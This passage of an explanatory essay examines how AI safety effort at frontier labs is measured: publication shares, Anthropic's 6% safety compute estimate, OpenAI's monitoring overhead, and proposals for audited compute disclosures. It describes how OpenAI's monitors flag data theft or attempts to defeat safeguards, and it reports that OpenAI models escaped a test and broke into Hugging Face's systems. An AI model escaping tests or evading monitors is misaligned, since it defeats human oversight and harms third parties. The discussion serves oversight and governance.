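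An even more complete collection would still leave out unpublished research. Labs publish a good deal of their safety work but keep most of what improves their best models secret. If *s* is the true safety share of a lab's research, *p* the fraction of safety work it publishes and *q* the fraction of other work it publishes, then

published safety share = *sp* ÷ (*sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*)

Suppose safety is 10% of a lab's research, and the lab publishes half of its safety work and 5% of the rest. Safety then makes up 53% of its publications. If the lab starts to publish 10% of the rest, perhaps because it has more products to announce, the figure drops to 36%, even though its researchers are doing the same work as before. Finke acknowledges that something like this may have happened at Anthropic, where the people behind products such as its coding tool may have become more vocal. DeepMind's figure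 may be distorted in a different way, because the company does a lot of scientific work unrelated to Gemini that it can publish freely.

Secrecy affects safety work too. Shah and Farquhar write that most of their team's work on mitigations is unpublished, as are its recent experiments with debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a weaker judge. Shah told Wiblin that the team increasingly needed people who want to get an obvious improvement into the product rather than "write a cool research paper about it". Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, expect the team to spend a growing part of its effort putting its research into practice. A lab that makes this shift may publish fewer safety papers in the years when its safety research has the most effect on its models.

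Outsiders also can't infer the size of a lab's safety staff from the number of papers it publishes. In the February 2025 post, Shah estimated that DeepMind and Anthropic had published similar numbers of AGI safety papers in 2023 and 2024, although he thought Anthropic's team was much larger. He took this as weak evidence that his own team was more productive per person, but called the comparison "very dumb" because it ignores quality and unpublished work. Outside collaborators also complicate the comparison. Over the previous year, around ten members of his team had supervised about 50 external researchers, who produced about 25 papers but weren't counted as DeepMind staff.

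## Compute figures published by the companies, and how to audit them

A lab can measure its own compute far more accurately than an outsider can count its staff or papers. The clearest example is in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on 17 September 2026. It covers how much of its AI R&D the company leaves to AI, how well staff can oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute.

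### Anthropic's figure of 6%

Anthropic estimated that safety research took about 6% of its R&D compute between 13 and 20 July 2026. IT之家 reported that safety's share was about 12% within AI-led R&D, which AI does mostly by itself under human supervision. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the release, gives the same two figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead gives 12% as AI-led R&D's share of all R&D compute, but this looks like a misreading.

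If safety used 12% of the compute in AI-led work and 6% of R&D compute overall, AI-led work's share of safety compute was twice its share of all R&D compute. Anthropic also found that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's R&D work in August, counted by task. If AI-led work used about a quarter of R&D compute in July, safety used 12% of that quarter and about 4% of the rest.

The 6% is a strict count that excludes mixed work and safeguard classifiers. A rival that included either could publish a bigger number without doing any more for safety. For this reason, Park writes that an outside check would require Anthropic to publish its category definitions with the figure, and would require someone to rerun the classifier on a random sample of the work. The mention of a classifier suggests that software sorted the work, so the 6% also depends on how well that software recognises safety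 research. Anthropic describes its measurements as prototypes, according to IT之家, and accepts that comparing labs would require a common method and independent checks.

The figure also covers only one week, which is a short time in AI research. Suppose a lab's safety experiments use 6% of its R&D compute and a large training run uses 30%. If the run ends and the lab uses those chips to serve customers instead, safety's share of R&D compute rises to 8.6% (6/70), although safety researchers have no more chips than before. Anthropic chose the week and published the result two months later, so outsiders can't tell whether the week was typical. A monthly series would be much better evidence, and the company hopes to keep publishing. It expects the numbers to shift if labs agree to slow down.

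Safety research's share of all compute depends on how much of the total goes to R&D. If R&D takes between half and three-quarters, safety research used 3–4.5% of Anthropic's total compute that week. Either way, the company was below the 9% of R&D compute in Gan's baseline and far below the one-third target for budgets.

Anthropic has reasons for tracking compute beyond safety research. Wheatley reported that Anthropic said the allocation shows where developers are concentrating their efforts, and that compute could be "a critical lever in a future pacing effort". Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's examples included reserving compute for safety and limiting the share available to AI research agents.

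Anthropic describes compute as among the most verifiable inputs, and an auditor could confirm its total fairly easily, but would have much more trouble confirming the 6% attributed to safety research. Earlier research that Gan reviews found that outsiders can detect and quantify compute, and that cloud providers can see whether a workload is training or inference. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, because both may involve training similar models on similar chips.

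### OpenAI's 20% monitoring cost

A month earlier, OpenAI had published a more impressive-sounding percentage in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which put the compute needed for a new monitoring system at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, explains that the percentage applies only to the inference the system monitors, and reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring. A reader who saw only the headline could easily mistake the figure for a fifth of OpenAI's total compute.

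The system's detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which look for behaviour such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools. For its stronger Astra model, it requires the monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

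If the monitored inference were 10% of OpenAI's compute, the monitoring system would add 2% to the company's compute needs. Even if OpenAI monitored everything its chips did, with the same 20% overhead, monitoring would take a sixth of the new total (20 parts in 120). The company says the overhead varies substantially between workloads.

Monitoring is an operating expense of using powerful models. It may stop an agent from stealing data, but unlike safety research, it does not by itself teach anyone how to train an agent that would not try to. OpenAI likewise treats monitoring, alignment and security as separate safeguards, and says it is also investing in alignment research, but gives no compute figure for it. Monitoring also grows with the activity it covers. If OpenAI doubled its reinforcement learning with tools, it would need about twice as much monitoring, so counting monitoring as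 safety compute would raise the total simply because the company was training more.

The compute used for monitoring is also unrelated to OpenAI's vaguely worded 20% pledge of 2023, even though the numbers match. It could count towards the pledge only under the broader reading that Altman and Kwon gave in 2024.

The system still takes real resources, and OpenAI made other sacrifices that summer that a compute share would not record. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. These delays sacrificed speed, which a lab in a race has the most reason to protect. But OpenAI also had strong self-interested reasons to take these measures. In July its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, and a second incident could have been very expensive.

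A pause can even inflate the safety share. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its new, more secure research environments first, while many other workloads waited. Safety's share of the compute in use may therefore have risen in August without safety researchers getting any more of it.

### How an audited disclosure would work

Anthropic and OpenAI each chose what to count, which total to use and when to measure. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes taking much of that choice away from them. Under Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures (VCAD), labs would regularly report how they use their compute and independent auditors would check the reports. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and wants labs to start slowing down as soon as possible. A week later, on 17 November 2026,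 Dean and Larsen published a detailed procedure:

1. The company logs every workload, recording its chip-hours, the type of chip, who ran it and what it was for.
2. It converts the chip-hours to a common unit, such as hours on an H100.
3. It uses AI and human reviewers to sort the workloads into categories, and estimates how much compute sat idle.
4. It publishes the allocation, perhaps every two weeks.
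5. An independent auditor verifies what it has published.

The log contains enough detail for an auditor to trace what a job did. An entry for an R&D job includes its code, its datasets and a link to any AI agent that started it. An entry for monitoring links to the workload being monitored. The conversion in the second step would show when a team has been given old chips, as the Superalignment team was. If an old chip does 40% of the work of an H100, 1,000 hours on it should count as 400 H100-hours.

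Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with a disclosure from an imaginary lab.

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results fed back into training | 2% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

If non-capabilities R&D counts as safety research, the safety share in this table is 4% of all compute, or 5.9% of R&D compute (4 parts in 68). Adding the safeguard classifiers raises the share of all compute to 8%.

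In a second example, the same lab has deliberately slowed down and uses 19% of its compute for capabilities R&D and 11% for non-capabilities R&D. Non-capabilities R&D has almost tripled as a share of all compute, but it has risen more than sixfold as a share of R&D compute, from 5.9% to 37%, largely because the lab has cut the rest of its R&D. A reader who saw only the 37% would greatly overestimate how much safety research had grown.

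"Non-capabilities" does not mean quite the same as "safety", although Dean and Larsen sometimes use the terms interchangeably. They count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities R&D, even if it also makes them safer, so the 4% leaves out much useful safety research. It may also include work that has little to do with safety. Under Westover and Sheffield's related definition, narrow product development also counts as non-capabilities work. A lab that used 3 of its 4 percentage points to adapt products for customers would publish the same figure as one that used all 4 for safety.

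Dean and Larsen concede that they cannot define capabilities R&D precisely and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't classify work that greatly improves their models as something else. This is reasonable for capping capability research, but less so for measuring safety research. Westover and Sheffield suggest that if reviewers find the definition too hard to apply, narrow safety work could also count as capabilities. The disclosure would then be harder to cheat on, but it would no longer include a safety figure.

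### Safeguards against misreporting

A company under pressure to slow down would be tempted to relabel capability research or run it where the auditor cannot see it. Lifland therefore says the auditor should check that the visible compute follows the claimed allocation and that the company is not using hidden compute, since accurate logs for some of a lab's chips would not show how it uses the rest.

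Each disclosure would also include its method, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and an estimate of its error rate. The company would pick perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects at random, weighted by compute, and describe each one. If a tenth of the compute in that category went to capability research, the chance that none of the 30 picks came from it would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. If only 2% did, the chance would be about 55%. If the descriptions are honest and detailed enough for a reader to recognise capability research, the sample would therefore probably expose large-scale relabelling, though it could easily miss small amounts.

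Dean and Larsen also want false reports to have legal consequences. They would first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish, and later move them into financial filings or a regulation with serious penalties. They hope chief executives and boards would then check the numbers carefully to protect themselves. They still see a risk that executives would lie, staff would conspire without their leaders' knowledge, or a company would meet the letter of the rules while defeating their purpose.

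Dean and Larsen think the basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have so much to gain from cheating. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% despite that incentive. If this means 6% of all compute, the example lab's capabilities R&D would lie between 58% and 70%, easily distinguishable from that of a lab that had cut the figure to 19%. But its non-capabilities R&D could be anywhere between 0% and 10%, so an audit that works well for capping capabilities research may be too imprecise to measure a safety share this small. Dean and Larsen published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and write that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

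Anthropic has said that it will embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and have them monitor figures such as its compute allocation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has set a precedent for such access. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to state where Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers.

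The same arrangement could work for a compute total, since an auditor can certify a number without publishing the logs behind it. It would work less well for the safety share, because outsiders who doubt that a project belongs under safety need to know what the project was, and a company can always argue that such details would help its competitors.

### Where extra safety compute comes from

Regular disclosures would also show which other use of compute shrank when safety research grew. Gan built the economic model behind the baseline lab to study this trade-off. In the model, a regulator divides the lab's compute to minimise the risk of catastrophe, which Gan defines as a permanent loss of human control over AI. The regulator can reduce service to customers only by a limited amount and cannot delay any advance in capability by more than 12 months. The time limit represents a rival that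 might overtake the lab.

Suppose the regulator doubles the lab's safety share from 5% to 10%. If the extra 5 points come from the compute that serves customers, customers lose a ninth of their compute, and more capable models arrive on schedule. If the points come from capability research, that research's share falls from 50% to 45%. Gan assumes that the pace of capability research varies with the square root of its compute, so the research slows to √(45/50), or about 95%, of its earlier pace.

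Slower capability research gives safety researchers more time to learn before each more dangerous model arrives. But the lab also spends longer at each level of danger, and customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that the lab could give them once it no longer needed to develop stronger models. In Gan's baseline, it is better to take safety compute from customers if they could use all those chips at once, but better to take it from capability research if they would end up with less than 63.5% of the lab's compute.

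The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than about 64% of the lab's compute. Gan cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, taking the compute from capability research comes out better in the model, even if customers could use everything it freed.

Two labs could devote the same share of their total compute to safety and still differ in commitment, because where the compute comes from matters as much as the size of the share. A lab that diverts chips from capability research shows that it will accept slower progress for the sake of safety. This is a harder test of commitment than diverting chips used to serve customers, which gives up revenue but doesn't put the lab behind its competitors.

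Gan's most striking results concern the risk of catastrophe. Taking compute from customers, at a cost of 11.5% of their services, and spending relatively more of it early cuts the probability from 75% to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. The starting risks are assumptions, and Gan presents the results as a conditional scenario built on judgements about risk. The model adds up the danger over time into a total hazard *H*, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of

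*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*)

The policy lowers the probability from 75% to 51% in one case and from 25% to 14% in the other. The corresponding hazards fall from 1.39 to 0.71 and from 0.29 to 0.15. The model's main finding is therefore that the policy removes a little under half the hazard, whatever the starting risk. This result depends on the assumptions that safety research reduces all later danger and that the pace of learning follows safety's share of compute.

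Early spending helps through the same mechanism, because knowledge gained at the start protects against all later risks. This counts against the reading of OpenAI's pledge in which most of the compute would arrive in the fourth year, at least if the team could have used chips well sooner.

Gan also examines whether a regulator should promise a constant safety share before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. Among the constant shares tested, promising one early does only slightly worse than waiting to choose until that is known. A constant share also grows with total compute, unlike the fixed amount in OpenAI's pledge. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so a 5% share provides eight times as much compute after 18 months.

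Safety work that also advances capability is the exception, because it changes how much a lab gives up by keeping its promise. The regulator would need to know the size of that effect before deciding what share was feasible. A lab could reduce this problem by promising a share for narrowly defined safety research, as in Anthropic's count. Uncertainty about how well the research would go would then be a weak excuse for refusing to commit to a number.
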